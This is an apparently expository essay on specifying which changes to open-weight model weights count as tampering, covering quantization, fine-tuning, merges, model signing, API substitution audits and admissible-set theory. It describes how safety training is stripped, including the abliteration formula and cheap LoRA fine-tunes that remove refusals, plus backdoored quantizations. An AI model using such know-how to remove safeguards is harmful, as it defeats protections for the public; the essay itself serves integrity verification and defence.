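# Specifying which modifications to model weights should count as tampering

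## Modified copies of released models and the question of tampering

Tampering with an AI model means changing its weights in a way that a check on the model's integrity ought to reject. The weights are the numbers that the model combines with a user's text to compute a reply, and a typical language model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the replies are good. They are stored in a few hundred large tables, called matrices, and anyone who has the matrices and the fairly short program that runs them has the model.

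Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others, including Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, make open-weight releases, in which they publish the weights of at least some models for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them or monitor what people do with them.

Most of the large publishers put a model through safety training before releasing it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two widespread methods. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the second. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the human preferences. The most relevant result here is that the model refuses requests such as those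 for help with a fraud or a bomb. Some services also put a separate filter in front of the model, but the refusals themselves come from the same weights that produce the model's grammar and arithmetic, so a person who can edit the weights can remove the refusals.

People often modify released weights, mostly for reasons unrelated to refusals. The resulting model is a derivative of the original. An integrity check compares the derivative with a trusted copy of the original, called the reference model, and accepts or rejects it. Someone must first specify which modifications are tampering and which are permitted changes that the check must accept. This is hard to specify because harmless and harmful modifications often change the weights in very similar ways.

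### What the common modifications do to the weights

Format conversion changes a model the least. It stores the same numbers in a different file layout, often GGUF, which suits ordinary home computers. Every weight can keep its exact value even though the file's bytes change throughout.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Released models commonly use 16 bits per weight, while 4 bits allow only sixteen different values. A simple version picks a step size for each small block of weights and rounds every weight in the block to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.0537 becomes 0.06. Almost every weight changes, but none by more than about half a step. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from roughly 16 gigabytes to between 4 and 5, so it can run on a good laptop instead of needing a specialist graphics card.

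Fine-tuning is further training on new data. Full fine-tuning changes each matrix *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, with no restriction on Δ*W*. Low-rank fine-tuning, of which LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the standard form, restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices, giving *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, but if *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, training only has to find the 131,072 numbers in *B* and *A*. People often publish only these two matrices, in a small file called an adapter, which users add to the original model.

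A merge combines two or more models of the same design, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. Pruning zeroes the weights that seem to contribute least, so that the model takes less memory or runs faster.

There are two main ways to remove a model's refusals. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on examples that show the model complying. This takes little money or computing power. Sokhansanj cites one team that used LoRA to remove most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, and another that made Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly everything it had refused, using a hundred hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

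The second kind, "abliteration", needs no training at all. The editor runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a reply), and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives the refusal direction, *u*, which the editor scales to length one. As Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, explains, the edit then makes the model's internal state orthogonal to that direction. For each matrix that writes into the state, this amounts to

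*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*u*ᵀ*W*),

after which the matrix can no longer write anything along *u*. The subtracted term is one column multiplied by one row, so it is a low-rank update of the smallest possible size, with the same algebraic form as a LoRA adapter of rank one. An edit of this shape can also strengthen refusal. Hurtado accordingly warns that a measure of how far a weight change concentrates in a single direction cannot, on its own, distinguish the removal of refusals from their addition.

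### How many modified copies there are

Hugging Face is the largest public hub for these files, and anyone can upload a model there. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. It is uncertain how many are derivatives, because uploaders supply the tags that link a model to its parent, and some leave them out.

The best-documented family is Alibaba's Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 180 to 210 new ones a day. The total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, a rise consistent with that rate, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, and The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out the discrepancy.

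An undated table on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, breaks an earlier Qwen total of 134,553 down by type: 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantized copies. These proportions may be unreliable, because the table shows zero merges for all twenty publishers, though merges exist, and its count of quantized copies looks too low. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF alone.

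Many derivatives descend from other derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg reconstructed family trees across 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). In one example, a language model from IBM's Granite series had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from it, five as fine-tunes and the rest as quantized copies. Only two of those eighteen had derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original.

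The most often quoted count of models without their safety training is 8,608 repositories (a repository is one upload page, usually holding one model). Sokhansanj collected them through a keyword search, from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts up to 9 September 2025, and they had at least 43 million downloads in total. The keywords included "roleplay" as well as "uncensored" and "abliterated", so some of these models may refuse as much as the models they were made from. Sokhansanj tested a sample of twenty with fifty unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

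Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues at 10a Labs (2026) report a later and larger count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They searched uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, used a language model to sort the results, and kept 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original models with refusals removed, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets. No human checked the sorting, and because the two studies searched differently, the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth. The second study's monthly figures are better evidence of growth. Producers released about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when Heretic, a tool that performs abliteration with a single command, appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards.

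Two thirds of those 12,360 repositories are compressed copies, made by people who quantized a model from which somebody else had already removed the refusals. Such a copy is faithful to its immediate parent but has lost the safety training of the original release. Whether it counts as tampering therefore depends on which of the two models it is compared with.

### Who needs a verdict

A publisher wants to know whether a file that carries its name is its model. It has the original weights, which are the best possible reference, and it can use a digital signature to verify exact copies. It may also care about harmless changes, because its reputation and licence terms are attached to the name. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have looser licences than their parent models, sometimes departing from the original terms.

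A hosting platform receives files from strangers, about two hundred a day for the Qwen family alone. Hurtado frames the platform's task as determining whether an upload has had its refusal mechanism removed, and proposes that such uploads be reviewed rather than rejected. Speed matters because copies spread. Garcia and colleagues report that by the time one repackager's account disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its 936 compressed models already existed elsewhere.

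A company that deploys a downloaded model has a narrower concern, which is whether it has installed the model it intended to. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) lists the ways it might not have. An attacker may swap the weights in a registry or during the download, an insider may alter them later, a label may be wrong, or a developer may pick up an abliterated variant by mistake. The company may also want the model to be safe, which is a separate requirement. Messenger found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a standard release by the French firm Mistral AI, complied with 95% of the harmful requests tested, so a company could confirm that every weight was authentic and still have a model that rarely refuses such requests.

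Regulators care more about what a modified model can do to the public, and who is responsible for it once someone other than the publisher has changed it, than about the identity of the file. They have recently taken an interest in refusal removal. WYSU (2026) reported that members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, and that Representative Andy Ogles afterwards called the ready availability of such software frightening. These models are available on the same public sites as other models.

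### Why a file hash cannot decide

The standard tool for detecting altered files is the cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string called a digest. Two copies of the same file always give the same digest. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest, in no discernible pattern, so comparing digests shows whether two files are identical but not how they differ.

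Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and confirms that its digest matches the one on the publisher's page. If an engineer then quantizes the model to 4 bits, the digest no longer matches. The same happens if another engineer abliterates the original to suppress its refusals. The check can't distinguish a routine change from the kind it exists to catch. Messenger notes that hashes verify bit-exact matches and fail for legitimate variations such as quantization and format conversion.

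One fix would be for the publisher to issue a digest for every quantized version it approves, but other people make most quantized versions. Of the 28,531 GGUF conversions in The AI Wire's summary, Qwen had published 54. Different recipes for 4-bit quantization also produce different bytes, so an approved list would need an entry for each recipe and would still reject an equally faithful copy made with an unlisted recipe.

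Adapters cause the opposite failure. If a user runs the original weights with a separate adapter trained to remove refusals, the resulting model is not the one the publisher released. The digest of the original file is still correct, so a check of that file alone would pass.

### Six test cases

A definition of tampering has to classify particular examples better than a hash comparison does. The six examples below all start from the same imagined release, a chat model with eight billion weights (close to the most common size in Sokhansanj's collection) and ordinary safety training. The publisher's file is the reference model.

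1. A hobbyist quantizes the model to 4 bits to run it on a laptop and changes nothing else.
2. A retailer fine-tunes the model on polite, harmless customer-service transcripts. The model's refusals weaken as a side effect, which researchers have seen happen in practice, and nobody at the retailer notices.
3. Somebody removes the refusals on purpose, by abliteration, and uploads the result.
4. A developer averages the weights of two clean fine-tunes of the release, one for programming and one for French, each of which refuses whatever the original refuses.
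5. A supplier of school software trains the model to refuse more, so that it also declines questions about drugs and weapons that the original would have answered.
6. A hospital fine-tunes the model, with the publisher's consent, to answer clinical questions that the original refused, such as how much of a common painkiller is fatal.

Few people would dispute the verdicts on two of these copies. A tampering check should accept the 4-bit copy, because otherwise it would be useless on a hub full of 4-bit copies, and it should reject the abliterated model, because that is the kind of change it is meant to catch. Even these two cases are hard to separate by the amount of change, since quantization changes nearly every weight and abliteration can leave many matrices untouched.

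The retailer's model and the abliterated one may end up answering some of the same harmful requests. They differ in the intent behind the modification, which can't be determined from the weights. Whether intent should matter depends on who is assessing the models. A deployer would want to know about the lost refusals in either case, while a platform that bans accounts for deliberately removing refusals would have reason to treat the two uploaders differently.

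The school's model is nearly the opposite of the abliterated one, because it was edited to refuse more. A publisher that wants its name only on its own weights has grounds to reject it, but a regulator worried about dangerous answers has hardly any. More refusal is not always safe, though, since secretly making the same edit to a model that a poison-control line relies on would be sabotage.

In the hospital's case, whether the modification counts as tampering depends on whether it was permitted, and no measurement of the weights can establish that. Another party could produce identical weights without asking anyone.

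The merged model has two parents and a common ancestor, so an auditor can compare it with any of three reference models and may get a different distance from each. Both parents refuse properly, but their average may not, and the developer who made it may never have tested whether it does.

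## Tampering as any unauthorised change

The strictest definition treats every change as tampering unless someone with the right to make it has signed for it. A copy that bears the publisher's name must be bit-identical to what the publisher signed. A derivative must have an unbroken chain of signatures from the original, with the result of each step signed by someone entitled to take that step. Much of the appeal of these tests is that an auditor can apply them without knowing how language models work.

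### Signing and checking a model

A digest on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page, because an attacker who can replace a model can often replace the digest next to it. Digital signatures deal with this by using a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

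A released model is usually a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads) and often a template for laying out conversations. The main standard for signing such folders comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it covers all these files with one signature. The signing program hashes each file *fᵢ* and lists the digests next to the file paths *pᵢ* in a manifest,

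*m* = {(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*pₙ*, *H*(*fₙ*))}.

The signing tool signs a manifest of the model's file hashes with the private key and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. A user who downloads the model checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash does not match, the whole model fails verification. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model, where deleting one configuration file makes verification fail even though no weight has changed.

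If a private key leaks, a thief can sign anything with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account, and a public log records the event. Users then check that the signature is tied to an account they recognise, such as an official company email address.

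A valid signature gives users limited information. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about a file's integrity (its digest), its provenance (who made it, from what inputs and by what process) and its properties (such as its benchmark score). All these claims depend on whether the user trusts the signer. CoSAI also warns that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

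The signature must also cover everything that affects the model's replies. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that are usually left unsigned. It notes that signing the complete bundle and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but that publishers on open hubs rarely do this. Adapters leave a similar gap. A strict check can reject a folder with an extra file, but it will not detect an adapter that the user loads from elsewhere.

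### Chains of signed derivatives

To extend the idea to derivatives, anyone who modifies a model would publish an attestation, a signed statement that gives the parent's digest, the result's digest and the process that produced the result. Software developers already use such statements. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto, a framework in which signed records let a user check that the expected steps produced a program. In *Software attestations*, the related standard SLSA treats files as nodes in a graph and attestations as links that can join more than two nodes. This suits merged models, which have several parents.

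Suppose a derivative *Mₖ* descends from the publisher's model *M*₀ through *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on. The strict definition accepts *Mₖ* if and only if the publisher signed *M*₀ and, for every *i* from 1 to *k*, a member of *Eᵢ*, the set of parties entitled to make that change, signed a valid attestation linking *Mᵢ* to its parent or parents. CoSAI recommends something close to this, with a new signature after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantization, and puts linked signatures at the second of its three levels of maturity. Google (2025) proposes that users verify the signature when a model reaches a hub, when they deploy it and when they train it further.

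Hugging Face's self-declared "base model" labels record the same family relationships with much weaker evidence. A label contains no digest identifying the exact version of the parent. The uploader can name the wrong parent by accident, or on purpose to make a harmful model look ordinary. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for verifiable records of AI components, notes that the hub's model cards lack a tampering history. A signer can also lie about a parent, but the signed claim identifies both the signer and one exact file, so others can hold the signer accountable.

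*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest quantizer can insert a backdoor and sign the resulting file as validly as an honest one. The signature shows who made the file but not whether it follows faithfully from the original weights. Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a list of everything that went into the conversion: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, any calibration data, the software build, and the tokenizer and other non-weight parts. Other people could then repeat the conversion and compare digests.

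The hardest part of the definition is the set *Eᵢ*, because cryptography can't determine who is entitled to change a model. A licence may settle this, but often in a surprising way. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many open-weight models, allows anyone to modify and redistribute the work if the changed files carry a notice. Someone who abliterates such a model and labels the change therefore has the copyright holder's permission. Many uploaders state no licence. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 32% specified one. In practice the verifier has to fill in *Eᵢ* with a list of trusted signers, as CoSAI's scheme assumes. Two careful verifiers with different lists may then disagree about whether the same file is legitimate.

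### How far signing has spread

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced version 1.0 of the model-signing software in April 2025. The chip maker NVIDIA adopted it early. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, and gives a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature identifies what NVIDIA published, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA received the right weights from Meta.

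IBM signs its Granite models but still describes the feature as experimental and warns of breaking changes. Developers have built a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub, that automatically signs each model under the uploader's account during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). If every hub did this, nearly all new models would have signatures, including the abliterated ones. The signatures would expose an impostor who used Meta's name, but they would not show whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

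There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face. The best recent evidence is about the records a signed chain would need. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the hub's 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, of which 198 contained usable weight files. None recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion). Only 19 model cards named the release of the quantization software. For most people who run models on their own computers, then, the chain would break at quantization even if the publisher had signed the original.

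### Permission and harm

"Tampering" usually implies that a change was both unauthorised and harmful. Signatures provide evidence only about authorisation, and there are well-documented cases of authorised files turning out to be bad.

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 downloads in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and each matched the official file exactly in every matrix, so nobody had corrupted them. At least for the Qwen model that accounted for four of the seven, the cause was a crude compression recipe. Adding calibration data, with the same weights and software, restored much of the lost ability at three of the four compression levels. If Ollama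 had signed the seven files, all of them would have passed a signature check.

A milder example comes from *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model whose developers released their own compressed versions. On eight test prompts, the 4-bit version never gave the same reply as the full-precision model, and in one reply it gave 12 as the figure for a pair of slippers where the original gave 2. The developers recommend the 8-bit version or larger. Their 4-bit version is fully authorised, but a user might still prefer a good unauthorised conversion.

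The six test cases show the same separation. Bit-identity rejects all six because each changes the weights. The signed chain's verdicts depend on who signs. Suppose the publisher's licence allows modification, the three organisations sign their work and the verifier trusts them, and the private individuals sign nothing.

| Copy | Signed chain | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's 4-bit copy | Reject | Probably slight |
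| Retailer's fine-tune | Accept | Weaker, by accident |
| Abliterated model | Reject | Removed on purpose |
| Developer's merge | Reject | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| School's stricter model | Accept | Stronger |
| Hospital's model | Accept | Weaker on clinical questions, by agreement |

The verifier rejects both the hobbyist's file and the abliterator's because neither is signed. If the abliterator did sign, the verifier could still reject the file by leaving the abliterator off the trusted list, but it would first have to find out by other means what the abliterator had done.

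The retailer's model is more worrying because it passes. The retailer was entitled to fine-tune the model and signed the result truthfully, but its customers still receive a chatbot with weakened refusals. The retailer could add a signed safety score, one of CoSAI's property claims. The score would be useful, but it would come from testing the model's behaviour, and the signature would show only who reported it.

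Under the strict definition, the hospital did not tamper with the model, but a company that produced an identical file without asking for consent would have, even though both files would give the same answers about fatal doses. This distinction makes sense for enforcing an agreement, but a regulator concerned about overdoses would want to know who can use each model.

### Model substitution behind an API

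Permission matters most to customers who never see the weights. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends prompts and receives replies. The customer pays for a named model but can't check it by hashing the weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes model names in such services as claims rather than cryptographic attestations. A host can save money by quantizing the model or replacing it with a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) argues that an undisclosed substitution breaks an implicit contract with the user even when the host means no harm. Quantization, the most routine change on a public hub, can therefore count as a violation in itself.

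Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to detect such changes from the replies alone. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the published weights, collecting about ten replies per prompt from each. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two replies can differ even when the models are identical. The test therefore asks whether the replies come from the same probability distribution. It scores the similarity *k* of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token, and estimates

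*D* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)],

where *p* and *p*′ are replies from the trusted copy, *q* and *q*′ are replies from the API, and all four answer the same prompt. If the distributions are equal, replies resemble each other as much across the two sources as within each, and *D* is zero. To learn how large the estimate can get by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the trusted copy.

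In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It could also detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A test this sensitive would probably flag most fine-tunes that people make for ordinary reasons.

The team then audited 31 endpoints (one model at one company) in the summer of 2024, covering nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the genuine model, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed significantly from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, or 35%, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. With the thresholds they used, chance alone should produce less than one failure. Only two companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the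 replies. One of them, Together.ai, disclosed quantization and passed every test. (Liang co-founded that company, and the paper states that it did not share the results with any audited provider before publication.)

A failure doesn't show what the host changed, which could be the weights, the decoding settings or a hidden watermark. It also doesn't measure damage. On the programming prompts, the estimated distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The 35% figure is also more than two years old, and companies may have changed their practices since.

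Later audits disagree about whether quantization should count. *IMMACULATE* (2026) lists serving a model at 8 bits after advertising 16 as a form of dishonest execution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls the equivalent 4-bit swap a cheat and calculates how many queries an auditor needs to catch it:

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*),

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one reply from the substitute gives it away, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing it. For a small Qwen model and a prompt with highly variable answers, *q* was 0.42, so about 72 queries would expose a host that diverted a tenth of its traffic. A prompt with more predictable answers gave a *q* of 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of 0.05. Hosts can exploit such weaknesses. Patodiya cites the finding that checks based on outputs are unreliable when a host quantizes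 the model or substitutes another for only part of its traffic.

*KBF* (2026) takes a more tolerant approach, identifying a model by the limits of its factual knowledge. It tested two large models through nine provider routes, some serving 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and rejected none of them. That is the right result for a customer who wants to know whether the host has swapped in another model, but a customer who paid for 16-bit weights would also want the test to detect the lower precision.

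*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial endpoints, measures how far each service's output probabilities are from those of the model's developer. It penalises a difference unless the host has disclosed it, for example by adding "FP8" to the product name. This is probably the fairest rule for a paid service, because the customer can accept the cheaper version or go elsewhere. But it does not protect people whom the customer might harm with the model, since a host could also disclose that a model has been abliterated.

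### Unsigned but honest derivatives

The main objection to the strict definition is that almost all honest derivatives are unsigned. Most people who modify a Qwen model, for instance, did not ask Alibaba for approval and did not need to. A check that rejected all their models would raise so many false alarms that users would soon switch it off.

Signing by publishers might leave out many of the quantized files in use, which weakens defenders' reply that publishers need to sign only the popular versions because most people download those. Some publishers already produce their own quantized versions, but two recent papers that list their GGUF sources suggest that people often get them elsewhere. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) took three of its fifteen files from the model's developer, IBM, and the rest from Unsloth, a conversion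 specialist. *PRISM* (2026) lists seven repositories, one of which belonged to the developer. These are researchers' choices and may not match those of ordinary users.

It would help more if the specialists signed as well. There are few of them, with just 61 accounts behind the 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample. Users could often check the specialists' files by repeating the quantization. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from a specialist who publishes unusually full details, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. Using only the information on the model cards, they could reproduce none of the 4-bit files. When they added two missing details, the precision chosen for each matrix and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor.

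In a separate test, fixing that compiler setting worsened the model's text prediction by a negligible 0.06%, but it was still not the default in September 2026. The quantizer must also publish the calibration statistics, because Liu and Tsai could not recompute them exactly from the same source text. With these records, anyone could confirm that the hobbyist's 4-bit copy was derived from the signed original, so a verifier could accept it without knowing or trusting the hobbyist.

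Fine-tunes are much harder to check in this way. To repeat the retailer's training run, an outsider would need its private customer-service transcripts and the same software and hardware settings. For fine-tunes and adapters, a verifier who relies on signatures must either trust the signer or examine the model itself.

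## Stating a tolerance as a set of permitted changes

A verifier who examines a model instead of trusting a signer needs a rule that covers every copy anyone might submit. Researchers who authenticate photographs faced the same problem. *PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) points out that Nikon and Canon built cameras that sign their pictures, but any later change breaks the signature, including crops and JPEG compression that most people would consider legitimate. The usual remedy in that field is to define a mathematical set of all the altered versions that a check must accept, and to treat everything outside the set as tampering.

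### The admissible set and two kinds of error

For a model with reference weights *W*₀, let *A*(*W*₀) be the set of copies that permitted changes can produce. Fei, Kundur and Kwong (2006) call such a set the admissible set in their work on watermarks for authenticating images. A copy *W* is tampered with if and only if it lies outside *A*(*W*₀). The smallest useful choice is *A*(*W*₀) = {*W*₀}, which a file hash enforces. The largest choice contains every possible model, so a check based on it would never reject anything.

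A working check runs some test, and the copies that pass make up its verification region, *V*. Fei, Kundur and Kwong build this region from the admissible set. An image verifier often has a secret key but no copy of the original picture, so it has to accept anything that a permitted change could have made from any validly marked picture. With *M* as the set of pictures that carry a valid mark under the key, this gives

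*V* = the union of *A*(*x*) over all *x* in *M*.

A model verifier who has the reference weights *W*₀ needs only one of these sets, *A*(*W*₀). Ideally, the set *V* of copies the verifier accepts would equal *A*(*W*₀), but in practice the two differ. Rejecting a copy that is in *A*(*W*₀) is a false alarm, and accepting one that isn't is a miss. Fei, Kundur and Kwong treat a watermark's robustness and fragility as these two error types. A robust mark gives few false alarms and a fragile one gives few misses, so the designer of a semi-fragile mark can measure both.

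It makes sense to average false alarms over the changes that honest people make. Misses need to be measured on the tampered copy most likely to pass, because an attacker will look for that copy. A check that catches all but one in a million randomly tampered models is useless against an attacker who knows how to make one that passes.

Both errors are defined relative to the specification. If *A*(*W*₀) contains a harmful model, a check that accepts the model has worked correctly, and a more accurate test would accept it too.

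Fei, Kundur and Kwong also require security against an opponent who knows everything about the scheme except the key. Many checks on open-weight models would have no key, so an attacker with the original weights and the specification can run the test on thousands of candidates and upload the most harmful one that passes. A secret could help some tests, such as those with hidden prompts, but it would not strengthen a rule such as "no weight may move by more than 0.01".

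### The reference channel

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into a possibly altered output. Engineers usually model a channel by measuring what it does. *Authentication with Distortion Criteria*, by Martinian, Wornell and Chen, considers an author who publishes a file, an editor who changes it, and a reader who wants to know whether the result came from the author. Here the system's designer chooses a reference channel, which defines what the editor may do and still have the result accepted. The designer doesn't try to predict what editors will do, because if security depended on that prediction, any behaviour it missed would be a weakness.

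This principle also suits model weights, since nobody can list every future way of modifying a model. Avoiding false alarms still requires predicting which changes people will make. A specification written without looking at how people quantize models might be secure but reject most of the files on Hugging Face. The principle also relies on readers refusing whatever fails the check, which gives editors a reason to stay within the limits. Users of public model hubs rarely do this at present.

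The simplest example in the paper uses a file of random bits and a channel that flips a fraction *p* of them. With 10,000 bits and *p* = 0.05, the editor may flip about 500. The reader has no copy of the original. The author and reader start from a public list of codewords, which are 10,000-bit strings spaced so that 500 random flips almost never make one look like another. They secretly mark a tiny random fraction of the list as admissible. The author then replaces the file with a nearby admissible codeword, which changes about 500 bits, and publishes it.

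The reader finds the codeword closest to the file it receives and checks whether that codeword is on the secret list. After about 500 random flips, the closest codeword is still the published one, so the reader recovers it and can see exactly which bits the editor flipped. After a much larger change, the closest codeword will probably be a different one, and an attacker who does not know the secret list can only hope that it is on the list. In a related example from Martinian and colleagues, the list contains a fraction 2^(−√*n*) of the codewords, where *n* is the length of the file in bits. For 10,000 bits, that is one codeword in 2¹⁰⁰, and the attacker's chance of success is no higher.

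Tolerating changes means accepting some errors in both the published file and the recovered one. Let *D*ₑ be the fraction of bits that the author changes before publication and *D*ᵣ the fraction by which the recovered file differs from the original. For long files the system can reach *D*ₑ = *D*ᵣ = *p*, and *D*ᵣ can't go below *p* however much the author changes, so a larger *p* means more errors in both files. If the author changes nothing, *D*ᵣ rises to one half, which is no better than guessing each bit at random.

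When *p*, the permitted fraction of changes, is 0, both distortions can be zero. The author publishes the original file, the reader recovers it exactly, and a single flipped bit causes a rejection. This is an ordinary digital signature, so the strict definition of tampering is a special case of this one.

A verifier with a trusted copy of the original, *x*, avoids most of this machinery. It can compare the two files directly and accept a copy *y* if it belongs to

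*A*(*x*) = {*y* : *y* differs from *x* in at most *pn* bits}.

Nobody has to alter the original, so it is not distorted. But for *n* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.05 the set contains more than 10⁸⁶⁰ files, and an attacker can choose among them instead of flipping bits at random. The bits of a model also differ in importance. In a 16-bit weight, one bit holds the sign, while flipping the last bit usually changes the value by less than one per cent. A limit on the number of flipped bits counts both the same, so it would be a poor specification for weights.

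Martinian and colleagues compare their reference-channel system with systems that measure how much an edit changes a file's meaning and accept the edit if the result is below a threshold. If the measure is wrong, an attacker can find an edit that changes the meaning greatly but scores below the threshold. In a reference-channel system, the same mistake makes the published or recovered files less faithful than they need to be, but doesn't let a forgery through. Since accurate models of meaning are hard to build, they conclude that threshold systems are intrinsically less secure in practice.

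That argument only partly carries over to models. The reader in that argument is safe because the recovered file depends only on what the author did, not on the editor's changes. Somebody who downloads a 4-bit model wants to run that model rather than recover the original, so they also run the editor's changes, including any harmful ones the specification permits. A well-chosen reference channel makes the boundary of the permitted set definite, but somebody still has to find out whether the models inside it are safe.

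The paper also describes a layered version with two channels, one for mild edits and one for harsh ones. The reader recovers a good copy after mild edits, a rougher copy after harsh ones, and nothing if the edits fit neither channel. For models, this suggests two nested admissible sets, where the inner one might contain faithful conversions and the outer one ordinary fine-tunes. A hosting platform could then label an upload as a copy or a derivative instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

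### Method and purpose

Lin and Chang, who designed a way to authenticate JPEG-compressed photographs, distinguish a manipulation's method from its purpose. They argue that an authenticator can test only the method. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Every manipulation has a method, which is the operation somebody performs on the data, and a purpose, which is what that person hopes to achieve.
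2. When people call a manipulation malicious, they are judging its purpose.
3. An authenticator receives only data. The data can bear traces of the method, but the same method can serve good and bad purposes.
4. An authenticator can therefore test only the method, and its designer has to decide in advance which methods to accept.

The first premise is as true of models as of photographs. The second is weaker, as the retailer's accidental weakening of refusals shows. People object to some changes because of their effects, whatever the motive.

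The third premise is the strongest. A rule that checks only whether a model's weights are in the admissible set can't distinguish the hospital's model from an identical one made without the publisher's consent. Distinguishing them requires giving the check more information. For example, it could accept pairs (*W*, *a*), where *a* is an attestation that the publisher agreed to the change. An upload page can also provide evidence of purpose, such as the word "uncensored" in the title, but a dishonest uploader would leave that word out.

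Lin and Chang's conclusion is too narrow for models, though, because an auditor can run the weights. Sending the abliterated model a few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals measures the effect of the change rather than its method or purpose. An edited photograph affects what viewers think, but a verifier can't compute that effect from the pixels without a theory of what the picture means. Because a model's replies come directly from its weights, the auditor can see the effect on the prompts it tries, which is still much more than the image authenticator sees.

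The conclusion is also too optimistic about methods. A verifier cannot tell from the difference *W* − *W*₀ alone how it was produced, and abliteration can leave the same rank-one shape as a harmless adapter. Repeating the operation, as Liu and Tsai did with quantized files, does test which method was used, but for most fine-tunes a verifier can measure only the size and shape of the difference.

### Allowed differences between weights

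Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, translate the admissible set into weights almost directly. They divide the model into blocks, each usually one matrix, and write the change to block *i* as Δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = *W*\*⁽ⁱ⁾ − *W*₀⁽ⁱ⁾, where *W*\* is the fine-tuned model. The policy sets a class *Fᵢ* of permitted changes for each block, and a model complies if and only if

Δ⁽ⁱ⁾ ∈ *Fᵢ* for every block *i*.

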